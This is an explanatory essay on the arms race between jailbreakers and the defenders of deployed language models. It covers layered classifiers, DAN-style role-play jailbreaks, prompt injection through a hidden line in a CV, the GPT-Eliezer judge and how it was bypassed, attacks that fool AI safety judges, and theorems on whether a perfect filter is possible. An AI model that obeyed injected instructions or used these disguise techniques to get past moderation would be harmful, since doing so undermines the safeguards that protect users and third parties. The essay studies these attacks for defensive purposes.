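# The arms race between attackers and defenders of deployed language models, and whether AI-based moderation can end it

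## How deployed language models are guarded, attacked and patched

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing. A company deploys a model by letting other people use it, through a chat website or an interface that their software can call. Most users want help with code, homework or letters. A few want help with malware or poisons, and the training that makes a model useful to chemists also makes it useful to these users.

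A safeguard is any measure that keeps a deployed model from helping with harm. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model to give an answer that its safeguards exist to prevent. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, users have kept finding new jailbreaks as developers have closed old ones. Whether anything can end this arms race, including a second AI that checks the first one's work, depends a good deal on how the safeguards work together.

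### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the AI company Anthropic offers the public, to write a working attack on a piece of office software.

The oldest safeguard is safety training, which takes place before a model reaches users. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests by showing it examples of them, which now include known jailbreaks. Nobody relies on this training alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published just before the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but other safeguards would still have to catch the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse.

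The next safeguard is a moderation model, a separate AI system that reads the user's prompt, the main model's answer or both, and blocks what it flags. Most moderation models are classifiers, which sort text into categories such as harmless and harmful. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request to the Fable models and everything else the model reads, including files, web results and stored memory. Text that somebody else wrote can therefore trigger a block. If a classifier flags the request for attack code, Fable does not answer. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 by default takes over the request under its own safeguards, and the user sees a notice about the switch.

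A harmless-looking prompt can produce a harmful answer, so developers also check the output. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says that input monitoring looks for attempts at misuse, while output monitoring catches unsafe answers before the user sees them. The two have started to merge. Anthropic began with separate classifiers for prompts and answers, which it trained on examples generated from written rules. It later replaced them with a single classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. In its account of the newer system, Anthropic explains that it made the change because an answer in disguised language can look innocent without the prompt that set up the disguise.

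Checking every exchange with a large model takes a lot of computation, so developers run a lighter check first and use a heavier one only on the conversations it flags. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower "safety reasoner" compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the answer pauses partway through, and a separate check either stops it or lets it continue. Google has put similar classifiers, called probes, into its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the 2026 paper behind them, found that pairing a probe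 with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy for little computation.

Safeguards can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI runs access programmes for security professionals whose identity and purpose it has checked. Under one of these, Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92% of test tasks that called for a demonstration exploit (code showing that a software flaw can be used), compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers high-risk.

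The last layer works after the conversation is over. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns across an account. Anthropic can warn the account holder or close the account. This is slow, but it can expose a user whose questions are harmful together even though each is harmless alone.

Engineers call the whole arrangement defence in depth. If three layers each let through one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand passes all three. But the failures may not be independent. A disguise that gets past the main model may get past a classifier for the same reason, in which case the extra layer adds little. OpenAI says it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them, and Anthropic found that its activation probes and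 text classifiers catch partly different things. Neither company quantifies the remaining overlap. Defence in depth also doesn't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs the copy can leave out the moderation model.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, objects to treating the term as a synonym for "jailbreak", as people often do. In his wording, as preserved in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking attacks "attempt to subvert safety filters built into the LLMs themselves", while prompt injection attacks an application that combines its developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text from elsewhere.

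David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model does. The recruiter is the user and the victim of this prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Some definitions of prompt injection are broader. OpenAI counts a user's attempt to override a developer's instructions as "direct" prompt injection, and text planted in web pages or documents as "indirect".

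Prompt injection and jailbreaks allow different defences. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers to limit what the system can do while it handles untrusted text, for instance by denying it access to sensitive tools while it reads incoming email. An injected instruction can then do little. This remedy doesn't work for a typical jailbreak, because the harm lies in the answer itself and the user is the one who wants it.

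### A turn of the cycle

ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, and within weeks users were sharing prompts that asked it to play a character. Safety training had taught the model to refuse certain requests, but it refused much less reliably when playing a character with no rules. The best-known of these prompts were called DAN, for "do anything now". When OpenAI changed the model and a prompt stopped working, users posted a new numbered version with a more elaborate story. Role-play is still used to attack models. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it alongside social engineering, very long inputs and strings of near-gibberish.

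The cycle still begins when somebody finds a jailbreak, but there are now more procedures around it. A friendly finder can report it to the developer. Anthropic takes submissions through the bug-reporting service HackerOne, and OpenAI has a team on call around the clock. An unfriendly finder may keep the jailbreak secret or share it on a forum, so the developer must first detect it. AI Village's *AI Cyber League*, an introduction to a contest in attacking and defending moderation models, calls detecting jailbreaks "remarkably difficult" and says that experienced teams spend most of their time on it.

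The developer then patches the jailbreak by changing the model or its safeguards. The quickest responses are crude. The developer can ban the accounts involved or block a telltale phrase, and AI Village recommends doing so as a stopgap. Retraining a classifier takes longer, and retraining the main model takes longer still. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. OpenAI tests each new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to catch any that work again.

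Attackers vary their methods. When Anthropic's first classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, the attacks that still worked split up or disguised the harmful content so that no single piece revealed it. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads both sides of an exchange together. AI Village proposes judging a defence by how long attackers need to find a reliable bypass and how long defenders need to respond. The idea comes from the teams that fought spam at Facebook and Google, who never expected that work to end.

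### Why a model patch is weaker than a software patch

The word "patch" comes from software, and patches to language models often don't achieve what people expect of a software patch. In SQL injection, for example, a web attack nearly thirty years old, a visitor types a database command into a form and the site runs it. The fault is in a known place, the line of code that pastes the visitor's text into a command. A programmer can rewrite that line to send the command and the text to the database separately. The database will then not treat the text as a command, whatever the visitor types, so the repair also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

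David C argues that a language model has no specific place where a developer can make a repair, because it doesn't separate instructions from data and only predicts what comes next from the text so far. The argument concerns prompt injection, but much of it also applies to jailbreaks, because a refusal is a learned tendency too and can't be traced to a particular line of code. To close a jailbreak, a developer collects examples of it, pairs them with the desired refusals, and trains the model further, adjusting its parameters until it handles the examples correctly. Nobody can tell from the parameters whether the model will also refuse a paraphrase, a translation, or the same request inside a different story, so someone has to test it. Blocking known phrases works even less well because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

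In 2025, Rando and colleagues observed that developers often patch against the specific attack that someone has reported. They argued that newer models may therefore fail less often on average, but that the worst case, when a determined attacker targets the model, had barely improved. Later evidence is somewhat more encouraging. OpenAI generated half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests of Astra with an attack program whose output it had kept out of training. Astra still refused at high rates, so its training protected against at least some attacks it did not include. But OpenAI chose both the training and the test attacks, and an outsider's method may differ more from those used in training.

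Large programs always contain bugs too, so the contrast with software is one of degree. Anthropic says only that software flaws are in general "more straightforwardly discovered and patched" than jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are hardest to fix when they exploit some basic ability of the model, and Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreak severity allows a higher rating when no fix is near.

Moderation models ease part of the difficulty. A classifier is smaller than the model it guards and does only one task, so a developer can retrain it without disturbing the main model's other abilities. Anthropic had its new Fable 5 classifier ready in under three weeks. But a classifier is also a learned system, so developers face the same uncertainty about how far its training generalizes. OpenAI also has to train its activation classifiers afresh for each model, because the patterns they detect differ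 between models.

### What the attacker needs

An attacker is often said to need only one route that the defender has failed to close. Repeated attempts add to this advantage. If a defence stops 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. After 3,000 tries, the chance is about 95%. In some of its tests, OpenAI allows n attacks and passes the model only if it withstands all of them.

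Real attempts are not independent. An adaptive attacker, who studies a particular defence and changes method in response, learns something from each refusal, so the true risk may be higher. A developer who closes the account after the fiftieth try lowers the risk.

Defenders also can't just block more requests, because nearly all traffic is legitimate and blocking a harmless request (a false positive) loses customers. Many disputed requests are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang both want to know where the hospital's software is weak. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. This margin limits legitimate work in biology. When Anthropic revised the biology safeguards in August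 2026, it conceded that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research and drug development.

One forbidden answer is seldom enough to do serious harm. OpenAI hypothesizes that a would-be poisoner or bioterrorist needs repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single biological answer that slips past one layer of defense. If it is right, the attacker must succeed repeatedly without being noticed, which partly reverses the usual asymmetry, in which defenders must block every route and attackers need only one. The hypothesis is more plausible for laboratory work than for hacking, where one good exploit may be all the attacker lacks. It also doesn't reduce the risk from users who split a harmful project into steps that are each permissible, and who may never need a jailbreak.

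### Three meanings of "ending the arms race"

People who ask whether the race can end may mean quite different outcomes, and evidence that rules out one may not rule out the others.

(a) *No jailbreak exists.* This would mean that no prompt, however strange, can get a forbidden answer from the model. One working jailbreak disproves the claim, but no amount of failed red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) can prove it. The developers do not make this claim. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model. OpenAI thinks every model built on deep learning will probably have some universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. Companies have an interest in saying so, since it lowers the standard that customers and governments hold them to. But AI Village, which has no model to sell,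 agrees that a perfect model will never exist.

(b) *Jailbreaks exist, but finding one takes more effort than it is worth for serious harm.* This is the developers' stated aim. Whether they achieve it depends on how many hours of skilled work a jailbreak takes and how much its finder gains beyond what weaker models or public tools would have provided. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". But one expert may spend months on a jailbreak and then post it, after which others can use it with almost no effort. The difficulty of finding it then protects no one until the developer patches it. Anthropic's draft severity scale accordingly rates how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from how much effort it takes to use.

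(c) *Attackers sometimes succeed, but the developer catches them before harm follows.* This depends mostly on the later review of accounts, and on how much time passes between the forbidden answer and the damage. An attacker who still needs months of laboratory work gives the developer time to notice a pattern and alert the authorities, but one who obtains working attack code may leave only an hour. Catching attackers also helps only if it stops them. Anthropic's enforcement includes defences against fraudulent sign-ups because a person who loses one account can try to open another, but those defences don't prevent the person from turning to a different company's model.

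## The proposal that one AI should police another's answers

Six days after ChatGPT's public release, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman proposed in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* (2022) that a separate language model read each prompt first and decide whether the chatbot should see it. Armstrong and Gorman, co-founders of the company Aligned AI, posted the idea on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. GPT-Eliezer is named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who held that patches would not fix the fundamental problem. Armstrong and Gorman thought prompts should be vetted by someone at least as paranoid as Yudkowsky, but one person could not vet tens of thousands an hour, so they suggested having a language model imitate him.

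Armstrong and Gorman used ChatGPT itself as the judge in their tests. They told it to answer as Yudkowsky, warned it that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts, and asked whether each one was safe to pass to a superintelligent chatbot. A "no" would return an error message to the user. The judge rejected seven of the nine prompts in the post, including a request for burglary advice in verse and one for a drug recipe inside a fable. It let through a question about the time of day and a role-play prompt from which Armstrong and Gorman had removed every hint of malice.

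They reported that the method had eliminated jailbreaking in their tests so far, but they knew that nine hand-picked prompts were thin evidence. They estimated a 95% chance that somebody would break this exact version within a week, a 70% chance that variants would be useful for the safety of AI below superintelligence, and a 40% chance that they would be useful for the safety of superintelligent AI.

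Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, soon posted a prompt that the judge approved because the judge processed part of the user's text as its own instructions. Gorman replied that the approval was harmless, since ChatGPT gave no dangerous answer to that prompt. Barnes then wrote other prompts that passed the judge and did get harmful text from an underlying GPT model.

Other commenters complained that the judge was too strict. One, posting as Unnamed, tried four innocent prompts, and the judge rejected them all, including a request to retell *Beowulf* as a sitcom theme song. Another remarked that the real Yudkowsky would tell people to send nothing at all to a superintelligent AI, so the imitation was accurate but useless. Julian Bradshaw got more sensible verdicts by replacing Yudkowsky with "an AI researcher" in the prompt and dropping the request for an explanation.

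A commenter called Platinuman also noticed that ChatGPT was already sending prompts to a separate moderation model, so a cruder version of the idea was in use while the jailbreaks spread. Armstrong and Gorman argued that as language models became more capable, the judge would understand its instructions better and detect more attempts. Companies have since built much better judges, and whether such improvement makes the approach work depends on several separate claims about how a judge differs from the model it guards.

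### Whether judging is easier than answering

Checking an answer often takes less ability than producing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that a writer has to search a vast number of possible texts while a judge only has to assess one. Anyone who has a judge can build a writer by proposing candidates until one passes, so the extra work in writing is the search.

There is some evidence from mathematics that models are better at checking answers than at producing them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved open-ended problems and then checked their own solutions step by step, and human annotators decided which steps were correct. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. If this carries over to moderation, a judge can be smaller than the model it guards, which matters commercially because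 the judge has to read everything.

It may not carry over from proofs to moderation. A step in a proof is either valid or not, whereas no exact test exists for whether a paragraph would help a poisoner. *Rubric Curriculum RL* itself notes that a judge without an exact check raises the expected quality of what it selects but guarantees nothing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) adds that when a question has many acceptable answers, giving one can be easier than judging one, just as a bigger dartboard is easier to hit but its edge may still be hard to draw precisely. Most of the difficulty in moderation lies in borderline cases, since almost any judge can spot a plain request for bomb-making instructions.

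A judge may also need expertise of its own. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that models that couldn't solve difficult problems levelled off at a verification score of about 0.7 on them. By analogy, a small judge might pass a step in a chemical synthesis that only a chemist would recognize, or disguised text that the larger model can read and the judge can't. Armstrong and Gorman avoided this mismatch by using the same model as both chatbot and judge. This gave the judge all of the chatbot's weaknesses, and Bradshaw guessed that it would double the cost of each query.

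### One task, and the attacker's text

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, and many jailbreaks exploit that by making a refusal look unhelpful. An AI that judges another's answers doesn't have to keep a conversation going, so its developer can train it to produce only a verdict, which should make it harder to sway.

The separation can fail because developers often make judges by retraining chat models. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available moderation models and found that two of them sometimes answered the harmful request instead of judging it. Young suspects that these models were reverting to their earlier chat training, and that models trained from scratch as classifiers would be less prone to this. Only some models have this fault, and a developer can avoid it by making the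 judge output only a score.

A harder problem is that the judge reads text the attacker wrote. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the GPT-Eliezer post, compared the design to software open to SQL injection, because the judge received instructions and untrusted text through one channel. Armstrong suggested marking off the user's text with a random string of characters, but Barnes doubted that this would work against long prompts. A classifier that takes no instructions avoids this confusion, but it still bases its score on text that the attacker wrote or induced the main model to write.

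*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) studied common AI safety judges, which are language models that rate text as safe or unsafe. Changing only the style of the main model's output raised by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed. Attacks aimed at the judge caused some judges to pass every harmful output.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports still worse results. Human labellers rated 6,642 answers that four open models had given under several kinds of attack, and four AI judges then rated answers from the same collection. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did on average only slightly better than chance. But the labellers saw only answers that another AI judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to classify and make up most responses to attacks, so the judges would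 score much higher on everyday traffic. The result does show that a developer can predict little about how a judge will handle hard cases from its good record on ordinary text.

### Shared blind spots

A fallible judge can still be useful if it fails on different prompts from the model it guards. For illustration, if two layers each miss 5% of harmful exchanges and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If they miss the same exchanges, the pair still misses 5% and the second layer adds no protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, analysed seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many of them would fail under the same conditions.

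Language models tend to make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice results, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance agreement. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This complicates Armstrong and Gorman's bet, because improving a judge may also make its remaining errors more like those of the model it guards.

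Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much independent judgement a panel contains. Nine leading models from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

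effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. With nine judges and a measured φ of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Using judges from different companies didn't help much, since the three most similar pairs each consisted of models from different companies.

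The same correlation gives a rough middle value for the two-layer example. If each layer misses a share p of harmful exchanges, and their misses have correlation φ, the share missed by both is p² + φp(1 − p). With p = 5% and φ = 0.39, that is about 2.1%. The second layer would cut the misses by more than half, but would leave about eight times as many as if the layers' misses were independent. Kohli's judges were comparing sentences, not looking for harm, so the figure only illustrates how strongly a moderate correlation can matter.

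Evidence from moderation also suggests that models share errors. At least seven of Young's ten models misjudged each of 291 prompts out of 1,445, and most of these prompts were role-play scenarios or requests presented as research. Several of the ten models were poor judges, so some of this overlap would arise by chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found topics on which its four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong. Using a different kind of judge does not guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models and specialized decision models made correlated errors when both graded text against written criteria.

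A panel of correlated judges can still outperform its best member, though Kohli's did not. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 judge configurations beat every individual judge even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. In the same study, adding a judge from a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt for one already in use. Anthropic's pairing of text classifiers with activation probes may bring similar variety.

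All these correlations describe errors on a fixed set of texts. An adaptive attacker searches for prompts that both layers miss, so even a small overlap in their errors may be enough. But the attacker must get the same exchange past both layers, and a disguise elaborate enough to get past the judge may also confuse the main model.

### A judge of the judge

Armstrong and Gorman expected attacks on their judge and suggested adding a second judge to check the first. A commenter, rpglover64, asked why a judge should be any easier to make safe than the model it supervised. If the first judge needs checking because it is a fallible language model, the second does too, and so on without end.

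If every AI judge needs another to check it, adding judges can never provide certainty, but a company can stop at two or three layers and accept the remaining risk. Mathematicians have separately studied whether any filter could be perfect. For a company that wants fewer successful attacks, another judge is worth the expense if it makes mistakes on different exchanges from the existing ones. A judge that looks at the account's history is a better candidate than one that reads the same words as the first, because it has different evidence, which a single clever prompt can't rewrite.

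People have to check some of the verdicts. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when one model measures the accuracy of another that is at least as capable, no statistical correction can cut the number of human-checked examples needed by more than half. A company that automates its blocking faces a similar problem, because it can't rely on another model of the same kind to measure how often its moderation model misses harm.

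### Rare harm and false alarms

The most practical argument for an AI judge is that it can read every exchange before the answer goes out, which no company could hire enough people to do. But it will misjudge some of them, and when harmful exchanges are rare, even a low error rate can make most of its alarms false.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and that an AI judge catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,900. It blocks 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks are correct. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless exchanges instead, it would block about 500 of them, and about 16% of its blocks would be correct. For at least half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless exchanges.

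The harm from these errors depends on what a block does. With Claude Fable 5.2, a harmless question that is blocked goes to an older model, so the user gets a slightly worse answer. A system that was wrong 98% of the time would be intolerable if each flag closed an account.

The two-stage checks that developers already run make a block more likely to be correct. Suppose the second stage clears 99% of the harmless exchanges that reach it and keeps 95% of the harmful ones. Of the 5,095 flagged exchanges, about 90 harmful and 50 harmless ones stay blocked, so nearly two thirds of the blocks are correct, but five more harmful exchanges get through. This calculation also assumes that the second check can correctly sort exchanges that fooled the first, which it may not do if the two share blind spots.

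A developer can make nearly any classifier stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks, so strictness alone doesn't show that a filter is good. Barnes made this point about GPT-Eliezer, noting that OpenAI could have had a more cautious filter by moving its threshold. Young found that none of the ten models did well at both catching harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones, and that the most permissive model allowed nearly all prompts of both kinds.

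### Who writes the rules

Retraining a judge is easier than retraining the main model, but giving the judge new written rules to apply would be quicker. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works with 13 judges, three of them specialized safety models.

When given explanations of slang and events from after their training, the judges improved their average score by about a tenth on prompts that depended on such knowledge. However, they mostly failed to adjust to new rules. Under one altered policy, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Under a second, even neutral information on sensitive topics counted as unsafe. On prompts in four languages, following the altered policies required changing more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. They also did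 as well with no policy as with the standard one.

Alloula and colleagues then gave the judges the same rules with the labels "1" and "2" in place of "safe" and "unsafe", and the judges adapted more than twice as well. So the judges could follow the rules, but their trained notion of safety was getting in the way. The researchers warn that a business that writes its own policy may end up applying the policy of one of the big AI developers instead. The finding covers only rules placed in a prompt, and a company that retrains its judge on examples of the new rules, as Anthropic does, may get much further.

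An AI that polices another's answers still needs somebody to write good rules for it. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), checking an answer takes little effort only once a specification exists, and gaps in the specification carry over into every later verdict. Anthropic's classifiers rely on written rules called a classifier constitution. If its drafters forget a danger, that danger may never appear in the training examples.

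At present the companies write the rules. Researchers at the University of Chicago read the public policies of 14 generative AI tools and found that most state what they prohibit, but often in terms of service, FAQs and support pages, where users may struggle to find it.

No single set of rules would suit everyone. Alloula and colleagues point out that a question about alcohol counts as unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries but is unremarkable elsewhere, and that a journalist may need descriptions of violence that a general chatbot restricts. It also matters who is asking. A pharmacist, a crime novelist and a person in despair could all type the same question about a fatal dose, and a judge that sees only the text has to give all three the same verdict. Dual-use requests about computer security constantly raise this problem. Checking identities helps with professionals who are willing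 to register, but not with the novelist or anyone else who has a good reason to stay anonymous.

### Weapons and morals

These disagreements are smallest for weapons capable of mass killing. Hardly anyone defends a right to step-by-step help with making a nerve agent, and the people writing the rules can ask chemists which steps matter. The rules still have drawbacks, as biologists discovered with Fable 5, but the dispute is about where to put the boundary and how wide to make the safety margin. With politics, sex, religion and insults, people disagree about whether the content is harmful at all.

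Some people want moderation to cover much more than weapons. *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (Index on Censorship, 2025) quotes Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister, who said in July 2025, during a controversy over Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence." On this view, a company that filters its chatbot does not restrict anyone's freedom of speech.

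Lawsuits also give companies a reason to police their chatbots' answers. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes the case that the family of a 14-year-old boy brought against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, after he killed himself hoping to join a chatbot in the afterlife. The article also notes that social media moderators deal mainly with what users post, while a chatbot's words come from the company's own product. This makes it harder for the company to disclaim them.

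Those who want narrower moderation reply that users have a right to receive ideas and to get help expressing their own. Researchers gave several chatbots 140 prompts on contested subjects and reported in *AI chatbots refuse to produce 'controversial' output* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2024) that the chatbots refused 40% of them. Every chatbot refused to write a post against transgender women competing in women's tournaments, but most agreed to write one in favour. *That Violates My Policies*, by the research group The Future of Free Speech, blames vague company rules for many undue restrictions but found that some models had become more open by April 2025.

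FIRE, an American free-speech organization, worries more about governments. In the Character.AI case, it told the court that the First Amendment protects AI output. Without that protection, it argued, officials could dictate what chatbots say and change the orders whenever a new government took office.

The two camps often discuss different content. The refusals that free-speech advocates collect concern opinions, which a judge limited to weapons would not block. That judge also would not have flagged the conversations of the boy in the Character.AI case. Protecting him would have required a judge that could recognize a dangerous attachment in a long and mostly ordinary exchange, a task far more prone to error than spotting a recipe for a toxin.

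Broad rules also help attackers, because each topic a company forbids gives more people a reason to look for a jailbreak. Most of them are harmless users who want a rude joke or a one-sided essay, but they share what works, and a method found for a joke may also work for something dangerous. If a company has its AI judge block only a short list of grave harms, fewer people have a reason to look for ways around it.

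## Mathematical results on whether a perfect filter is possible

Unlike red-teaming, a mathematical proof can address whether any filter, even one not yet built, could stop every jailbreak. Since 2023 several groups have published such proofs, and most are proofs that a perfect filter is impossible. The headline claims tend to be stronger than the theorems, because each theorem holds only for a certain kind of filter and a certain definition of harm, and some require a model that exists only in the proof.

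### Why no program can judge every program

The oldest argument comes from computability theory, the study of which questions a computer can answer. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input. The classic example is whether a given program will ever finish running. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of what a program does that some programs have and others don't. No program can always tell whether a given program has such a property.

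*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to filters, because language models can write programs. A company might want its filter to block all malware and pass all other code. But a program could run a harmless computation and then delete the user's files, which makes it harmful only if the computation finishes. A filter that judged every program of this type correctly could also tell whether any given computation finishes, which no program can do.

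Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any finite text. They show that a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program could sort all texts into forbidden and permitted. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that ever do harm is not. Under an undecidable policy, every filter, including a language model, misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

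This is less serious than it sounds, because real models stop at a maximum length and so have a finite number of possible outputs. In principle, a table could list the right verdict for each. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which concerns the approval of AI agents, agrees with earlier work that exact evaluation is possible for restricted models with inputs of fixed length. The table would be far too large to write out. But Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem does not show that a perfect filter for a particular limited system would require a lot of computation.

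The theorem also sets no minimum on how often a filter errs in practice, since all its errors could fall on texts that nobody writes. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. But attackers do not follow a fixed pattern. Suppose that one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, that one attack in 100 succeeds, and that each success does at least $10 million of damage. The expected loss is then at least $10 per use, even if the filter's average error rate is very low. Amer and colleagues therefore want to replace rules of the form "never output X", where X depends on meaning or effect, with a tolerated error rate for a stated type of use and type of attacker.

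A perfect filter is sometimes possible for actions. A monitor that sees and can block every step a running program takes can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly, because it doesn't have to predict anything. This is useful for an AI agent that might delete files, but not when the harm comes from a person reading the model's answer.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), who works at the US standards agency NIST, draws the broader conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. But the proof doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion. It concerns a checker's inability to prove how long a program has to be to print a given prompt, which is a measure of the prompt's complexity. A filter could block the prompt without proving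 this. Vassilev's practical advice is still sound. The proof doesn't show attackers how to construct prompts that evade a policy, so defenders still gain by searching for new adversarial prompts and adding rules against them.

### Answers in disguise

Glukhov and colleagues also wanted a result for outputs of limited length. They assumed that a user can have the model disguise its answer in a way the user can undo, and that a harmful text remains harmful in disguise. Under these assumptions, any innocent-looking text could be a disguised version of a forbidden one, and a filter that sees only the answer cannot determine which disguise the user has in mind. To be certain of stopping harm, it would have to block everything.

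The proof assumes a model that can follow any scheme for disguising text without mistakes, which the models of 2023 could not do without outside tools. It also counts a text as forbidden if it could have a hidden forbidden meaning. A real filter can reasonably allow a cake recipe even though two people could have agreed that it stands for something else. Glukhov and colleagues add that the strict result does not apply to filters that check prompts and answers together, as Anthropic's newer classifier does.

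### A cheap filter in front of a powerful model

Cryptographers have found a different weakness, which comes from the filter's limited computing power. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved several theorems about it in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), later revised as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of work to solve, and the steps must be done in order, so extra processors don't help. Cryptographers proposed the first design in 1996. Nobody has proved that this design has no shortcut, but decades of experience suggest that it is sound.

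Given this assumption, the theorem holds for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. For each such source, there is a language model and a quick way to produce prompts that make it give harmful answers, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell those prompts from the innocent ones. "Cannot tell" means that the filter does at most negligibly better than guessing. The attacker and the model need no shared secret.

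The gap in computing power matters because the model has time to work out what a prompt conceals and the filter does not. Better training examples would not help, because they would not give the filter more time. Developers can't easily close the gap either, because they want a filter that costs little and hardly delays the answer. The 2026 version of the paper gives the example of Llama Guard 4, a moderation model from Meta with about 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models it might guard.

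Ball and colleagues say that "significantly faster" usually means t steps against t^ε steps, where t is the work needed to solve the puzzle and ε is a number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a model that could take a million steps could read prompts that a filter limited to a thousand steps could not. A guarantee of this form would not cover a filter that could take half a million steps. The paper nevertheless concludes that spending on safety "must match or exceed" spending on capability. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it rules out only filters that are much weaker than the model and leaves open how a slightly weaker one would do.

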